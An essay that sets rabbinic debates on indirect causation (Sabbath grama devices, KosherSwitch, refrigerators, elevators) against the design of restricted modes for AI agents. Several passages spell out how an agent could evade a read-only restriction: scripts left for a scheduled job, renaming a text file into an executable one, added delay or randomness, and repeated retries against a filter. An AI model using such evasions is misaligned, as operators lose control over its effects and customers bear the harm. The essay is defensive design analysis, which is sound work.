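The best-known argument about absent forces comes from the law of murder. In the tractate Sanhedrin of the *Babylonian Talmud*, the sage Rava considers a killer who ties up his victim and leaves him to die of heat. The court may execute the killer if the sun is already beating down, but not if the sun has yet to appear. According to My Jewish Learning's *Sanhedrin 77*, the medieval commentator Rashi classed the second killing as indirect because the cause of death was not present when the killer acted.

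Uncertainty can't explain this ruling, because sunrise is almost certain. An unusual manner can't explain it either, because killing someone by tying them up is no more usual at noon than at midnight. The delay and absent-force accounts can both explain it. Supporters of the other two could reply that murder and the Sabbath need not follow the same rule, as Rav Ashi said of damages and the Sabbath.

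The ruling concerns only what a human court may do. My Jewish Learning stresses that the rabbis did not permit any of these killings, and Rashi left the killer to the judgment of heaven.

The Ḥazon Ish applied the argument to milking on Israeli farms, where unmilked cows suffer and farmers stood to lose a great deal of money. Responsa for Today's *Milking on Shabbat* dates his work on the question to the 1950s. He ruled that a farmer may attach a milking machine to the cow while the current is off, which corresponds to the sun not yet having risen, and that the current may then come on automatically.

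For decades this was impractical, because without suction the tubes fell off the udder. Jachter (1998), in *Milking Cows on Shabbat Part III*, describes how Kibbutz Sdei Eliyahu found a way to hold them in place without power. Many dairies had adopted the method by 1995, but then another problem appeared when some cows leaked milk into the tubes before the current came on.

Auerbach therefore forbade attaching the tubes. He reasoned that the farmer wants the milk and wants it to come later only because it is the Sabbath. Auerbach's son, Rabbi Avraham Dov Auerbach, allowed it because most cows didn't leak at that stage. Rabbi Zev Whitman proposed sending the first drops to waste, which most authorities permit. The method was indirect in theory, but with real cows it could have an immediate effect. Software can also have immediate effects that its designers didn't expect, for instance if saving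 a file triggers a backup.

Soloveitchik rejected the comparison with the sun. According to a chapter by Jachter on Sefaria, Soloveitchik argued that the electricity is already working when the person acts, whereas the fire had not yet reached the jars and the sun had not yet risen. Jachter replies that the natural forces that move the fire and the sun were also present all along. He compares the electricity driving the timer to those forces, and the timer itself to the sun.

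I don't think either argument settles the matter. Most automatic processes have one part that is already running and another that has not started, and the verdict depends on which part one calls the force.

### A file and a nightly job

Suppose the agent investigating the failing server may write files in one folder but change nothing else. Years ago, an engineer set up a job that runs every script in that folder at 2 a.m. At 4 p.m., the agent saves a script there that restarts the database. The agent has made only permitted tool calls, but ten hours later the database restarts and customers lose their connections for thirty seconds.

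No rabbi in these debates was discussing software, so the following verdicts are an extension of their reasoning:

| Account | Did the agent restart the database? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | No, because ten hours passed | A job that runs every second |
| Uncertainty | Yes, if the job runs reliably | A job that often fails |
| Unusual manner | Yes, because leaving a script for a scheduled job is a normal way to run it | A job that should only archive files but runs one because of a bug |
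| Absent force | Disputed: the job is not running at 4 p.m., but the scheduler that will start it is | A job that is already running when the file arrives |

By the Ḥazon Ish's reasoning, the job resembles the sun that has not yet risen, so the agent caused the restart only indirectly. By Soloveitchik's, the scheduler resembles the electricity already driving the timer, so the restart is the agent's own doing. The Rosh, a medieval authority whom Jachter also discusses, held that a system that routinely works in a roundabout way does not count as indirect causation. A job that runs every night is routine, so his view also counts against excusing the agent.

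An agent that wanted to restart the database could deliberately meet the conditions in these accounts. It could add delay by choosing a weekly job. It could add uncertainty by giving the script a 50% chance of restarting the database each night. The chance of a restart within a week would still be 1 − (1/2)⁷, or about 99.2%.

The unusual-manner account would be the most dangerous to adopt. Newly discovered security flaws often provide a route that nobody normally uses, so an agent would have its best excuse when it had found a new way to break in.

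Checking each step separately also leaves a gap. Rava considers a man who pushes someone into a pit with a ladder in it and then removes the ladder. The court may not execute him, because when he pushed the victim, the victim could have climbed out. An agent could do something similar by saving its script as "notes.txt", which the job ignores, and later renaming it "notes.sh", which the job runs. Creating a text file in its own folder and renaming it both look harmless when checked separately.

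*Milking Cows on Shabbat* (Jachter 1998) describes another milking method, to which the Ḥazon Ish took a stricter approach. The farmer would start the machine with the milk running to waste, then redirect the flow into a storage tank. Each step seemed permissible by itself. The Ḥazon Ish objected because the rabbis had forbidden carrying an object from a public place to a private one by way of a neutral spot, even though they allowed each half of the journey. He reportedly allowed the method in cases of great loss. For an agent's restricted mode, his objection is a better model than Rava's ruling because he judged the whole sequence by its end result.

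### Whether causal distance should excuse an agent

I think a safety specification should accept none of the four accounts as an excuse. The operator wanted the database left alone, and customers lose their connections no matter how long the script waited or how odd its route was. The accounts concern a person's responsibility: whether he worked on the Sabbath, whether he must pay for damage, or whether a court may execute him. The rabbis didn't assume that one standard of directness would suit all of these purposes, so there is little reason to expect one to suit prevention as well.

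When the goal is to prevent a result, uncertainty matters only to the degree that it makes the result less likely. A 1% chance of erasing customer records is much better than a certainty, but it could still be far too high.

The mode failed whether or not the agent knew about the nightly job, and a specification that excused an agent for not knowing would leave the same gap open for the next one. Investigators should still find out what the agent knew. If it didn't know about the job, the restart shows mainly that the operator drew the boundary badly. If it read the job's settings and wrote the script to suit them, the restart is evidence that it was evading its restrictions, and the operator should trust it less.

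Delay also gives the operator a chance to prevent the effect. If the harness inspects the folder at 5 p.m., it can remove the script nine hours before the job runs. But the delay doesn't make the effect acceptable if nobody prevents it.

### The case for some limit

A rule that counted every indirect effect, however remote, would forbid the agent from doing anything. Reading a log uses a few milliseconds of processor time, so the server may answer a customer's request slightly later, and the customer may then click on something else. After a month, the server's data could differ in thousands of small ways as a result. Nobody could predict such differences or test for them, and the only way to avoid them would be never to run the agent. Since every run would break the rule, a violation would not help the operator detect trouble.

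This is a strong argument for a limit, but the limit shouldn't be a length of time or a number of steps, because an agent can add delay or steps to get past it. If the specification ignored everything after thirty days, a script could wait until day 31. Testers have to stop watching at some point, but that should not make later effects permissible.

A better criterion is whether the agent can steer the result. The agent can change what happens at 2 a.m. by changing the text of its script, but it can't choose what a customer clicks on by reading a log a few milliseconds earlier or later. In a similar ruling in the Talmud, Rav Papa holds that a man who throws a stone into the air is liable if it comes down at a slant and kills someone. Melamed explains that gravity alone moves a stone falling straight down, but a sideways path shows the effect of the throw. Rav Papa was deciding a murder case,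 and the application to software is mine.

Steering isn't a sufficient criterion, because some harm doesn't depend on the content of what the agent writes. If the agent saves 400 gigabytes of random characters in its permitted folder, the disk may fill up and the server may crash. The specification therefore also needs caps on storage, processor time and the number of requests.

It also has to treat people and programs differently. The agent's report may well influence the engineer who reads it, but the definition of an external effect already makes an exception for what the operator freely decides to do about the report. The nightly job should get no such exception, because it runs whatever it finds without anyone considering whether that is wise.

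Before the agent starts, the operator should find out which programs automatically read or run files from each permitted folder, and what they do with those files. If a job executes the files in a folder, the agent should not be free to write there, even if the folder is called "scratch". Algorand's rule that a read-only function may not call one that isn't read-only follows the same reasoning. On the failing server, the simplest solution is to give the agent a new folder that no other program uses, with a limit on its size.

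## Devices built to act indirectly, and the objections to them

The nightly job on the failing server causes a restart ten hours after a file is saved, although nobody designed it to get around a restriction. The Zomet Institute and the Institute for Science and Halacha deliberately build similar gaps between act and result into electrical devices, mainly so that hospitals, soldiers and disabled people can use them on the Sabbath without directly closing a circuit.

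### Scanners, extended states and removed impediments

In a scanner design, moving the switch does nothing by itself. A separate circuit that is already running checks the switch every few seconds and turns on the appliance if the position has changed. Shahmoon's *Matching modernity and Jewish law* describes a Zomet keyboard for doctors who have to fill prescriptions or discharge patients on the Sabbath. Each key is an on-off switch, and a mechanism cycles through all the keys to detect any that have changed.

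An extended-state device turns itself on for one second every few seconds. If someone moves the switch, the device stays on the next time it turns on. According to the theory behind this design, which Peninei Halakha's *Grama Solutions to Halakhic Problems on Shabbat* attributes to Zomet, the user has only kept the device from turning off.

The Institute for Science and Halacha prefers designs in which the user removes an impediment. For example, a beam of light falling on a sensor might keep an appliance from running, and blocking the beam lets it start. Rabbi Halperin, the institute's longtime director, argued that this is less serious even than grama, because the person has only obstructed an obstacle. Many rabbis disagree. In the institute's wall switch, as The Jewish Link explains, light closes the circuit instead. The switch emits flashes at random intervals, any of which can close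 the circuit by reaching the receiver, and it blocks them only in the "off" position.

In an explanation published by COLlive, Rabbi Yosef Braun compares removing an impediment to releasing a brake that was stopping the device from working. He compares extending a state to applying a brake that stops the device from turning itself off.

An ordinary light switch also fits the first description. Rabbi Yair Hoffman points out that it only removes a break in the path of a current that would otherwise flow. He thinks the law treats it more strictly mainly because the light comes on immediately. If such a direct act can be described as removing an impediment, the description can't do much to distinguish permissible devices from forbidden ones.

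### Making a call on the grama telephone

Lifting the receiver of a conventional telephone completes a circuit. Jachter explains on Sefaria that Zomet's "grama phone" instead sends out a pulse every ten seconds or so to detect whether anyone has lifted the receiver, and completes the circuit if so. No pulse is present at the moment of lifting, just as the sun had not yet risen when the killer in Rava's case tied up his victim. The Israeli army has bought hundreds of these phones for calls that are essential but not matters of life and death.

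Zomet's manual for a model with touch-sensitive keys describes a call in more detail. Touching a digit alters a current that is already flowing, which many rabbis treat more leniently than starting one, and the phone stores the digit in its memory. A red light dims briefly to confirm the digit. The caller then presses SEND, a button with no voltage on it. A circuit scans that button about every three seconds, and the phone dials a few seconds after the scan finds a change. The phone never acts while the caller is still pressing, so a scan that happens during the press can't make the result immediate.

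The engineering is careful, but the caller would hardly notice it. She enters a number, presses a button, waits a few seconds and talks.

### The oven that waits 15 to 25 seconds

Cooking is permissible on Yom Tov, so a family may want to raise the oven's temperature during the day. On some ovens with a Sabbath mode, pressing a key changes the heat only after a delay. The oven checks its settings at random moments, and 15 to 25 seconds pass before the heating element responds. Rabbi Heinemann of STAR-K permits pressing the keys on Yom Tov.

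Heinemann argues first that the delay makes the result indirect. STAR-K's *GramaChip Technologies* (2019) credits him with the general principle that any delay between a person's action and the melakha makes it grama, so at least one prominent authority relies on delay alone. He also argues that grama needs no special justification on Yom Tov. Isserles allowed grama on the Sabbath only in cases of great need. On Yom Tov, he let people put a candle where the wind would later blow it out, and he didn't repeat that condition. A later commentator suggested that "perhaps" festivals are more lenient in this respect. Heinemann takes a subsequent authority's citation of this suggestion as a full endorsement.

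Jachter isn't persuaded, though he grants that the Vilna Gaon, an eighteenth-century authority, seems to have been lenient too. A standard modern guide to Sabbath law gives no blanket permission for grama on festivals, and Zomet doesn't approve its own grama devices for non-essential use on those days.

In June 2008, leading rabbis in Israel and North America publicly ruled against pressing the keys. The translation in Yeshiva World News' *Preventing Transgression* (2008) bears the names of Rabbis Elyashiv, Karelitz and Wosner, among others. They argued that pressing a key is a direct act because it immediately closes a circuit and instructs the oven's controller, whatever the heating element does later. They added that some authorities don't apply the leniency of grama when the person intends the outcome. STAR-K replied that Heinemann stood by his ruling. The Chicago certifier's guide, cRc's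 *Ovens with Shabbos Mode*, calls the permission "not widely accepted".

Part of this dispute is about which event to count as the effect. The heat changes after a delay, but the signal inside the controller changes at once. Software has the same ambiguity. An agent that adds "restart the database" to a queue changes the queue immediately, before any restart happens.

Rabbi Moshe Sternbuch worried that the permission would extend to other electronic devices, since so many could use the same delay. Jachter gives the example of a grama phone in routine use on Yom Tov, which he says everyone would find intolerable. STAR-K (2016) agrees that someone could build a Yom Tov telephone or radio on this principle, but rejects both because they would denigrate the day. It defends the oven by arguing that the delay only lets people use a modern oven as they used gas ovens with pilot lights fifty years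 earlier. They may raise the temperature as needed and lower it to keep food from burning, but may not turn the oven on or off.

This defence depends on what the household can do with the oven, because if the delay were enough by itself, the telephone would be acceptable too.

### The KosherSwitch and its two random thresholds

The KosherSwitch, a wall switch invented by Menashe Kalati, adds chance to the removed impediment. In its Sabbath mode, it works as follows:

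1. A green light shows that the internal components are inactive. The user then slides a piece of plastic that has no connection to anything electrical.
2. After a random interval, the device draws a number below 100 and compares it with a randomly set threshold. It sends a pulse of light only if the number passes.
3. If the plastic is in the "on" position, the pulse reaches a receiver.
4. The device draws another number and compares it with another random threshold. If this number also passes, the lamp comes on. Otherwise, the device tries again later.

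*Switching device and method*, the patent for the switch, describes this as combining "mitigating factors" that Jewish law recognizes, including delay, an indirect causal link and uncertainty about the result. Its other proposed uses include a children's game, withdrawing life support, triggering the lethal dose in an execution and firing a weapon, though a random delay would be a poor reason to say that nobody had fired it.

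The uncertainty matters little to the user. Suppose every possible number and threshold is equally likely, and the device draws both afresh each time. By symmetry, the number exceeds the threshold about half the time. Each scheduled pulse has a 0.5 chance of being sent and a 0.5 chance of registering if sent, so the chance that it turns on the lamp is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average wait is 1/0.25 = 4 scheduled pulses, and the chance that the lamp turns on within n scheduled pulses is 1 − 0.75ⁿ.

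| Scheduled pulses | Chance that the lamp is on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 68.4% |
| 10 | 94.4% |
| 16 | 99.0% |
| 20 | 99.7% |

These probabilities are illustrative, but the actual switch seems to behave similarly. The Orthodox Union's *Is the KosherSwitch Kosher?* (2015) quotes Rabbi Aryeh Leibowitz, who called the device "brilliant" and said that in theory the light might stay off until after the Sabbath, but that in practice it comes on after 30 seconds. In the example, a pulse every 7.5 seconds would give an average wait of 30 seconds. The chance of the light still being off after an hour would be 0.75⁴⁸⁰, or about one in 10⁶⁰.

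A designer could also make each pulse much less likely to succeed without making the switch less useful. If each pulse had a 1% chance of success and the device sent ten pulses a second, the lamp would come on within 46 seconds 99% of the time.

Hoffman raises this objection when he asks why one should judge certainty by a single pulse and not by the whole series. Rabbi Dovid Schochet of Toronto likewise wrote, in a letter that COLlive quotes, that the operation is supposedly random but "within a short while there is a sure connection". Rabbi Gil Student is more generous in The Jewish Link, accepting that the two thresholds should satisfy authorities who define grama by uncertainty, but not those who require an unusual manner or a force that is not yet at work. Hoffman and Schochet have the better argument, at least about the result, because the user still gets her light even though chance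 and delay have changed the description of her act.

### Endorsements claimed and denied

Kalati said 29 rabbis had endorsed the switch, according to Ynetnews' *'KosherSwitch' helps Shabbat observant Jews control electricity in their home*. According to Student, five of the most prominent, Rabbis Neuwirth, Rabinovich, Sternbuch, Nebenzahl and Belsky, later denied approving it for common use. Rabinovich had published a ruling that effectively forbade such devices.

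The promotional video showed a one-second quotation in which Neuwirth agreed to the invention. Heilman, in *Is Kosher Switch really kosher for Shabbat?*, quotes a letter in which Neuwirth told the company that he had never considered permitting it "except for the needs of a sick person or security". Yisrael Rosen, the founder of Zomet, said no Orthodox rabbi had permitted this use of grama "for pure convenience".

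Rabbi Noach Oelbaum's case is less clear. He said in the video that using the switch involves no melakha, but he advised viewers to ask their own rabbis whether it was in the spirit of the Sabbath. His son told Heilman that the company had misrepresented this as an endorsement of regular use. The company denied misrepresenting anyone and said it had published the letters and videos in full.

Some of the confusion probably arose because a rabbi could approve the mechanism without approving it for every home. The same confusion could easily arise with an agent's tools if a security team approved a delayed-restart tool for emergencies and another team then added it to a read-only mode because it was "approved". An approval should state the permitted use as well as the tool.

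### Judging a device by how it appears to work

Under Melamed's test in Peninei Halakha, an action isn't grama if it makes an appliance turn on soon afterwards, as it would on a weekday. In that case, "the internal workings of the machine are not important". He therefore rejects automatic doors designed to open by grama and the *kalno'it*, an electric cart or wheelchair adapted for the Sabbath, which drives much like an ordinary one.

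Peninei Halakha's volume on festivals applies the same reasoning to a room where the lights come on when someone walks in. It compares walking in to using a remote control, because entering the room is the normal way to turn on those lights, even though nobody presses a button.

However, Melamed doesn't judge devices by their results alone. If turning a key arms a burglar alarm ten minutes later, through a scanner or another indirect mechanism, he counts it as grama and allows it in cases of great need, even though the owner still gets a working alarm. He cares that the delay is obvious enough to make the operation unlike a weekday one, but he doesn't fix its length precisely. His example in the festival volume is an alarm that takes about five minutes.

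Some authorities are stricter. Waldenberg and, reportedly, Elyashiv gave no leniency to devices engineered to work by grama, because using such a device as intended is no different from using an ordinary one. The Rosh's view that a routine system can't count as grama supports the same conclusion.

Defenders have two replies. Auerbach reportedly ruled that a method people use only on the Sabbath is not the normal way of doing something, which would help justify a switch with separate weekday and Sabbath modes. Student finds this hard to accept when the user moves the same switch in the same way. *In Memory of Rav Yisrael Rozen zt”l* (Jachter, 2017) instead limits the Rosh's view to systems that ordinarily work indirectly, such as a water mill. On this reading, the Rosh's view does not apply to a wheelchair adapted to work by grama, because people don't usually operate wheelchairs that way.

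Jachter's reply is reasonable for a wheelchair that few people need. It would not work for the KosherSwitch if that device became standard in all homes, as its promoter expected, according to Student.

### The worry about an empty Sabbath

Even a technically permissible workaround can seem to defeat the purpose of the Sabbath. In *Sabbath*, Abraham answers a soldier who had listed the grama devices on his base. One delayed the gate's opening until a few seconds after someone pressed the button. The soldier felt that a few tricks like this turned the Sabbath into a technical matter.

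Jachter cites a similar concern from the medieval commentator Nachmanides, who explained that the Sages banned business deals, among other things, because a person could otherwise avoid every technical violation and still not have a meaningful Sabbath. Unlimited grama would have the same result, since people could get all their work done indirectly. Schochet predicted that caterers would eventually cook on the Sabbath with a KosherSwitch.

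Other critics worry about what onlookers will learn. Halperin and his co-author Dovid Oratz wrote that a layman can't easily tell a grama switch from a standard one and might conclude that all switches are permissible. Their institute therefore allows its switch only where ordinary grama would be allowed, even though it considers the mechanism eligible for more leniency than grama. Hoffman compares giving children a KosherSwitch to giving them alcohol-free beer, since a product that may be harmless in itself may still teach a harmful habit.

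The best replies come from people who need the devices. Jachter wrote his defence after a rabbi asked whether disabled members of his community could use Zomet's wheelchairs and chair lifts, given Soloveitchik's objections to the theory behind them. Jachter encouraged him to permit them, relying partly on Rabbi Ovadia Yosef, a former Sephardic chief rabbi of Israel, who had declared the grama phone permissible "according to all opinions" for essential needs. Shahmoon tells of a nine-year-old girl who used to feel that she turned to stone from candle-lighting until the Sabbath ended. With a Zomet wheelchair, she could visit her friends and turn the jump rope for them.

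Dan Marans, Zomet's executive director, says the aim is to keep any violation as small as possible. Someone who has to cook for a sick person on Yom Kippur can cook a few drumsticks instead of a whole turkey. When critics accuse Zomet of trying to trick God, he answers that nobody can trick an all-knowing being, and that God left room in the law for these devices.

An opinion piece in The Jewish Chronicle argues that the appeal to the spirit of the Sabbath would also rule out practices that observant families already accept. They control their lights with timers, cover lamps that stay lit, keep food warm on hotplates, and carry things outdoors within a symbolic enclosure. The writer suggests that the KosherSwitch causes more anger because it gives every impression that a person is controlling the electricity.

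Marans's argument is strong when the alternative is a more serious violation or a day confined to bed, but weak for a light switch that someone wants for convenience. Similarly, being able to cancel a delayed restart is a good reason to add a delay to a mode that permits restarts, but it doesn't justify allowing restarts in a read-only mode.

### What an agent can bring about through its tools

Melamed wrote about appliances, but his starting point suggests that designers should judge an agent's restricted mode by what the agent can reliably bring about with its tools, as a user does with an appliance's switches, and not by the steps in between. His allowance for long delays should not apply to agents, because the operator wants to prevent the result however long it takes.

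All of the indirect designs have counterparts in ordinary software:

| Device | Software that works in a similar way | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | A controller reads a settings file every few seconds and makes the servers match it | Change one line, so that the controller shuts down a server |
| Extended state | A maintenance page disappears after a minute unless someone renews it | Keep renewing it, so that the site stays closed |
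| Removed impediment | A cleanup job waits as long as a file named "hold" exists | Rename the file, so that the job erases old backups |
| Random thresholds | A filter stops 75% of forbidden requests at random | Repeat the request, with a 94.4% chance of success within ten tries |

In the first three cases, a monitor that compared the servers immediately before and after the tool call would find no effect, just as someone inspecting the KosherSwitch while its green light is on would find none.

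Even a much better filter than the random one fails against a persistent agent. If a filter stops 99% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, an agent that can try 459 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a filter may stop the same wording every time, but an agent can reword its request. Repeated attempts are a realistic concern, because Lim and Neo found that agents tried to get past a read-only lock in most sessions. The harness should count blocked requests and end the run after a small number of them.

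Testers can measure how much control a mode leaves the agent. For a forbidden effect E and a time limit T, let

C = P(E within T, if the agent tries to cause E) − P(E within T, if the agent does nothing).

An ordinary light switch has a C of 1, because the lamp comes on if and only if someone flips it. The illustrative KosherSwitch has a C of 0.944 if T is ten scheduled pulses. A lamp on a timer that nobody can adjust has a C of 0. To estimate C for an agent, testers can copy the server, give a capable agent the tools that the mode allows, tell it to take the database offline, and count how often it succeeds over many runs.

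The estimate is only as good as the agent that makes the attempts, and T has to be long enough to include weekly jobs. The acceptable value depends on the harm, since a 1% chance hardly matters for turning on a lamp but probably does for erasing customer records. C measures only what an agent can cause when it tries, so a mode with a low C may still allow accidental damage.

Engineers still need to know the internal steps so they can find the routes an agent might use, such as the controller's settings file.

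## Unintended but inevitable effects: refrigerator doors and elevators

A person who opens a refrigerator to get milk may start the motor without meaning to, whereas a person who slides a KosherSwitch wants the lamp to come on. Most side effects of a read-only agent are unintended, like the motor starting. For example, when the agent opens a message to find out when the server failed, the mail program marks the message as read. Sabbath law has separate rules for unintended effects, which depend on how certain the effect is and whether the person has any use for it.

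### Four categories

Broyde and Jachter rely on four categories in their discussion of appliances:

| Category | Definition | Example | Usual ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended act (*davar she'eino mitkaven*) | A permissible act that may or may not have a forbidden result, which the person is not aiming at | Dragging a bench over soil, which may cut a furrow | Permissible |
| *Psik reisha* ("cutting off its head") | A permissible act that is certain to have such a result | Cutting off a chicken's head to play with it | Forbidden |
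| *Psik reisha* without benefit | The same, but the result is of no use to the person | Taking off clothes that give off sparks of static electricity | Disputed: most say rabbinically forbidden |
| Work not done for its defining purpose | The forbidden work itself, done on purpose but for some other end | Digging a hole only to get the earth | Disputed: most say rabbinically forbidden |

The first two categories differ in whether the effect is certain, and a high probability does not move an act from one to the other. According to Peninei Halakha's *Davar She-eino Mitkaven and Psik Reisha*, a person may drag a bed even though its legs will probably leave furrows. OU Torah's *Unintentional Acts of Labor* presents a passage in which Maimonides says that it does not matter if a furrow does appear.

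Authorities disagree most about the third category. The Arukh, a medieval dictionary of the Talmud, permits an act with an inevitable result if the person doesn't want that result. Most authorities consider it forbidden, but only by rabbinic law. Rabbi Ovadia Yosef, discussing the sparks from clothing, allowed an act with an unwanted, inevitable result if only the Sages had forbidden that result, but not if the Torah had.

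In the fourth category, the person does the forbidden work deliberately. Peninei Halakha's *Melakha She-eina Tzerikha Le-gufah* suggests that this is one action done for an unusual purpose, whereas a psik reisha has two results. An agent that deletes log files only to free up disk space is in a similar position. It has made a forbidden change, and its reason doesn't make the deletion a side effect.

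An operator could sort effects into these categories, but the line between the first two is too permissive, because a rule that allows any effect that isn't certain would allow a query with a 90% chance of crashing the server.

### Opening the refrigerator

Opening a refrigerator door can turn on a light and start a motor. The light comes on at once, every time, and helps the person find the milk. Almost all authorities therefore treat turning it on as psik reisha and forbid opening the door unless someone has disabled the bulb.

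The apparent exception is a short 1934 ruling by Rabbi Simcha Zelig Rieger of Brisk, who permitted opening an electric icebox because the person opening it doesn't care about igniting "the electric". Rabbi Yaacov Sasson argues that Rieger meant the motor. Broyde replies in *A Note Regarding Dayan Simcha Zelig Rieger's View of Opening a Refrigerator* that Rieger probably meant the light, since he treated the effect as immediate and certain, whereas the motor often starts late or would have started at that moment anyway.

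The motor is the harder case. Warm air enters through the open door, the thermostat registers the rise in temperature, and the motor starts sooner than it otherwise would. Many prominent rabbis forbade opening the door while the motor is off. Auerbach permitted it, for these reasons:

1. Starting a motor breaks no Sabbath law, because the current doesn't heat an element.
2. Even the Ḥazon Ish, who thought closing a circuit was building, would agree in this case. The motor would have started later by itself and will soon stop by itself. The refrigerator was also working already, so nobody has brought a dead appliance to life.
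3. At most, then, the person breaks a rabbinic rule against creating something new.
4. The person causes the start only indirectly, because the thermostat comes in between. Indirect acts are usually permissible only to avoid a great loss, but Auerbach didn't require this when the prohibition is rabbinic.
5. The person doesn't intend to start the motor.

He also argued that anyone who forbids opening the refrigerator door because it makes the motor start sooner should forbid opening a window or a curtain, or putting hot food near the refrigerator. These acts have the same effect, and nobody forbids them.

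Rabbi Yaakov Breisch objected that people can't rely on indirect causation as a regular practice. A household opens its refrigerator many times every Sabbath, so opening the door is not an emergency measure. Auerbach answered that regular use matters only if the person wants the result. American practice mostly follows Auerbach, although Rabbis Yosef and Yosef Eliyahu Henkin permitted opening the door but recommended waiting until the motor is running.

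For agents, Breisch's question is more useful than Auerbach's reply, which depends entirely on intention and so would not help an operator. A query that delays other users by a tenth of a second is trivial if an agent runs it once, but running it every second all day slows the server for those users, whether or not the agent intended that.

The fourth premise also depends on the hardware. Eliyahu Braverman (2014), in a Hebrew booklet on water meters, air conditioners and refrigerators, warns that most modern refrigerators contain sensors, so every opening of the door changes electrical currents and creates digital records. These effects are certain, and no thermostat delays them. A household could follow Auerbach's ruling exactly and still cause effects he never considered.

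### The passenger's weight

A Sabbath elevator travels up and down automatically and stops at every floor, so passengers don't press any buttons, but they still add weight to the car. In an elevator that hangs from cables, the car is balanced by a counterweight that, according to Scientific American, typically weighs about as much as the car carrying 40 to 45 percent of a full load.

Suppose the counterweight balances the car plus 450 kilograms of load, and the car can carry 1,000 kilograms. With one 75-kilogram passenger aboard, the counterweight is 375 kilograms heavier than the loaded car. The counterweight pulls the car up, and on the way down the motor has to lift the counterweight, with some help from the passenger's weight. With 900 kilograms aboard, the loaded car is 450 kilograms heavier than the counterweight. The motor has to lift the car on the way up, and on the way down the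 car's weight drives the motor as a generator. Some elevators turn the resulting electricity into heat. Others feed it back into the building's supply, as ASME's *Energy Efficient Elevator Technologies* describes.

Friction aside, a passenger in this elevator therefore adds to the motor's work on the way up only when the car is more than 45% full. In a hydraulic elevator, a pump pushes the car up without a counterweight, so every passenger adds to the pump's work.

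The first rabbis to rule on automatic elevators went into less detail. According to *The Use of Elevators on Shabbat* in Gray Matter IV, Rabbi Weiss forbade them because the rider's weight makes the motor draw more current. Breisch saw no difference between riding an elevator and riding a train, which Rabbi Schmelkes had forbidden as contrary to the spirit of the Sabbath. Henkin permitted automatic elevators because people may set their utensils to work before the Sabbath and the rider does no work. *Shabbos Elevators* (Stein, 2024) lists Rabbi Moshe Feinstein among those who forbid them, but Gray Matter IV infers from another of his rulings that he agreed with Henkin.

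### Halperin against Auerbach and Lev

Rabbi Halperin spent sixteen years on the question and consulted the leading manufacturers. Contrary to the usual worry, he concluded that a passenger may ride up but not down. The motor lifts the car on the way up, but the passenger's weight helps to move it down, so he is also responsible for the lamps, brakes and door motors that the descent activates. If the motor becomes a generator, he is responsible for the electricity too. An engineer who advised Halperin claimed that lights near the World Trade Center's elevators used to brighten around five o'clock, when the crowds went home.

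Auerbach replied that the car would have made the same journey empty, so the passenger accomplishes nothing. He compared this to writing in black ink over letters already written in black ink, which is not a violation. Halperin countered that someone who lights one candle while putting out another has broken the Sabbath, even though one candle is burning both before and after. He also pointed out that extra passengers make the car go slightly faster.

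They also disagreed about whether a motionless person acts through his weight. Halperin cited a law against driving a wagon drawn by two different species, which also holds liable a passenger who only sits in the wagon. The physicist Zev Lev answered that the passenger sets the animals moving by sitting down, not by remaining seated. He added that great rabbis had travelled on steamships over the Sabbath, even though added weight makes a ship burn more coal.

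Auerbach's third argument came from a rule about two people who do a piece of work together. If one could do it alone and the other could not, the weaker one's help doesn't count. The elevator can descend without the passenger, so the passenger's help doesn't count either. Halperin thought this was the wrong test. The motor draws less current with a passenger aboard, and he thought the test should be whether it could lower the empty car with that reduced current. If it couldn't, it needs the passenger's help.

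Lev disputed the factual claim about the generator, saying that the passenger creates no new current and that any power is lost in the wires. He also argued that even if the passenger did generate power, this would be work not done for its defining purpose, and so only rabbinically forbidden, because passengers want to reach the ground floor, not to generate power. Halperin replied that they do want the power generated, because generating it stops the car from going too fast.

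The disagreement in this last exchange depends on how one describes what the passenger wants. A passenger wants a safe descent, which requires braking, and the motor brakes by generating electricity. Lev counts only the safe descent as something the passenger wants, while Halperin also counts generating the electricity. Few passengers have thought about this, so asking them wouldn't settle the matter.

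The definition of an external effect adopted for agents partly supports both men in the first dispute. It compares what happens during a run with what would have happened without the run. The elevator would have stopped at each floor without the passenger, as Auerbach said, so the stops are not an effect of the passenger. The changes in current and speed are an effect of the passenger because they would not have happened otherwise.

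### Sensors, modifications and the 2009 ruling

STAR-K's *Going Up* (2024) lists devices in newer elevators that also measure passengers or react to them. An infrared beam detects someone in the doorway. In hydraulic elevators, sensors detect the car sinking when a person steps in and start a pump or open a valve to level it. Other devices track the motor's speed and the car's position, and a scale weighs the load continuously. Many of these devices change lights or readings on a control room panel that passengers never see.

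Rabbi Heinemann rules that technicians should disable these indicators and readings if possible. Stein, citing a conversation with him, reports that he was lenient about the scale because it weighs the car all the time and the passenger doesn't activate it. The two accounts could be consistent if he objects to the changing display and not to the weighing, but neither account includes this explanation.

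The institutes modify different things:

| Organization | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Institute for Science and Halacha | Disconnects the scale and the lamps and circuits that the descent would activate, and dissipates any electricity the car generates, so that passengers' weight has no effect on the descent |
| Zomet Institute | Disconnects the scale, deals with the door sensors and removes incandescent bulbs, but is more lenient about weight, at far lower cost |

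STAR-K recommends disabling the scale, the door sensor and the levelling sensors only while the doors are open, because that is when passengers get in and out. The equipment can still work during the journey. STAR-K also recommends a warning before the doors close, because someone who steps in too late will make them reopen.

In the autumn of 2009, four leading ultra-Orthodox rabbis in Israel, Elyashiv, Wosner, Karelitz and Kanievsky, forbade riding Sabbath elevators either up or down. Nahshoni reports in *Rabbi Elyashiv* that they relied on opinions from engineers and technicians, and that they told the public not to trust any institute's approval. Their notice, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Leading rabbis issue halachic ruling against Shabbat elevators*, also said that elevators change as technology develops. A 2001 law already required any Israeli building with several elevators to have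 a Sabbath control in one of them.

Yisrael Rosen of Zomet complained that the rabbis had heard only one side and given no reasoning that anyone could check. He knew of no recent change to the elevators, relied on Auerbach, and thought the refrigerators in the rabbis' own homes were more problematic than the elevators. Others worried about the residents. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *On uncertain ground after elevator ruling* (2009), the commentator Jonathan Rosenblum predicted that young couples would refuse apartments on high floors if it meant being trapped there every Sabbath.

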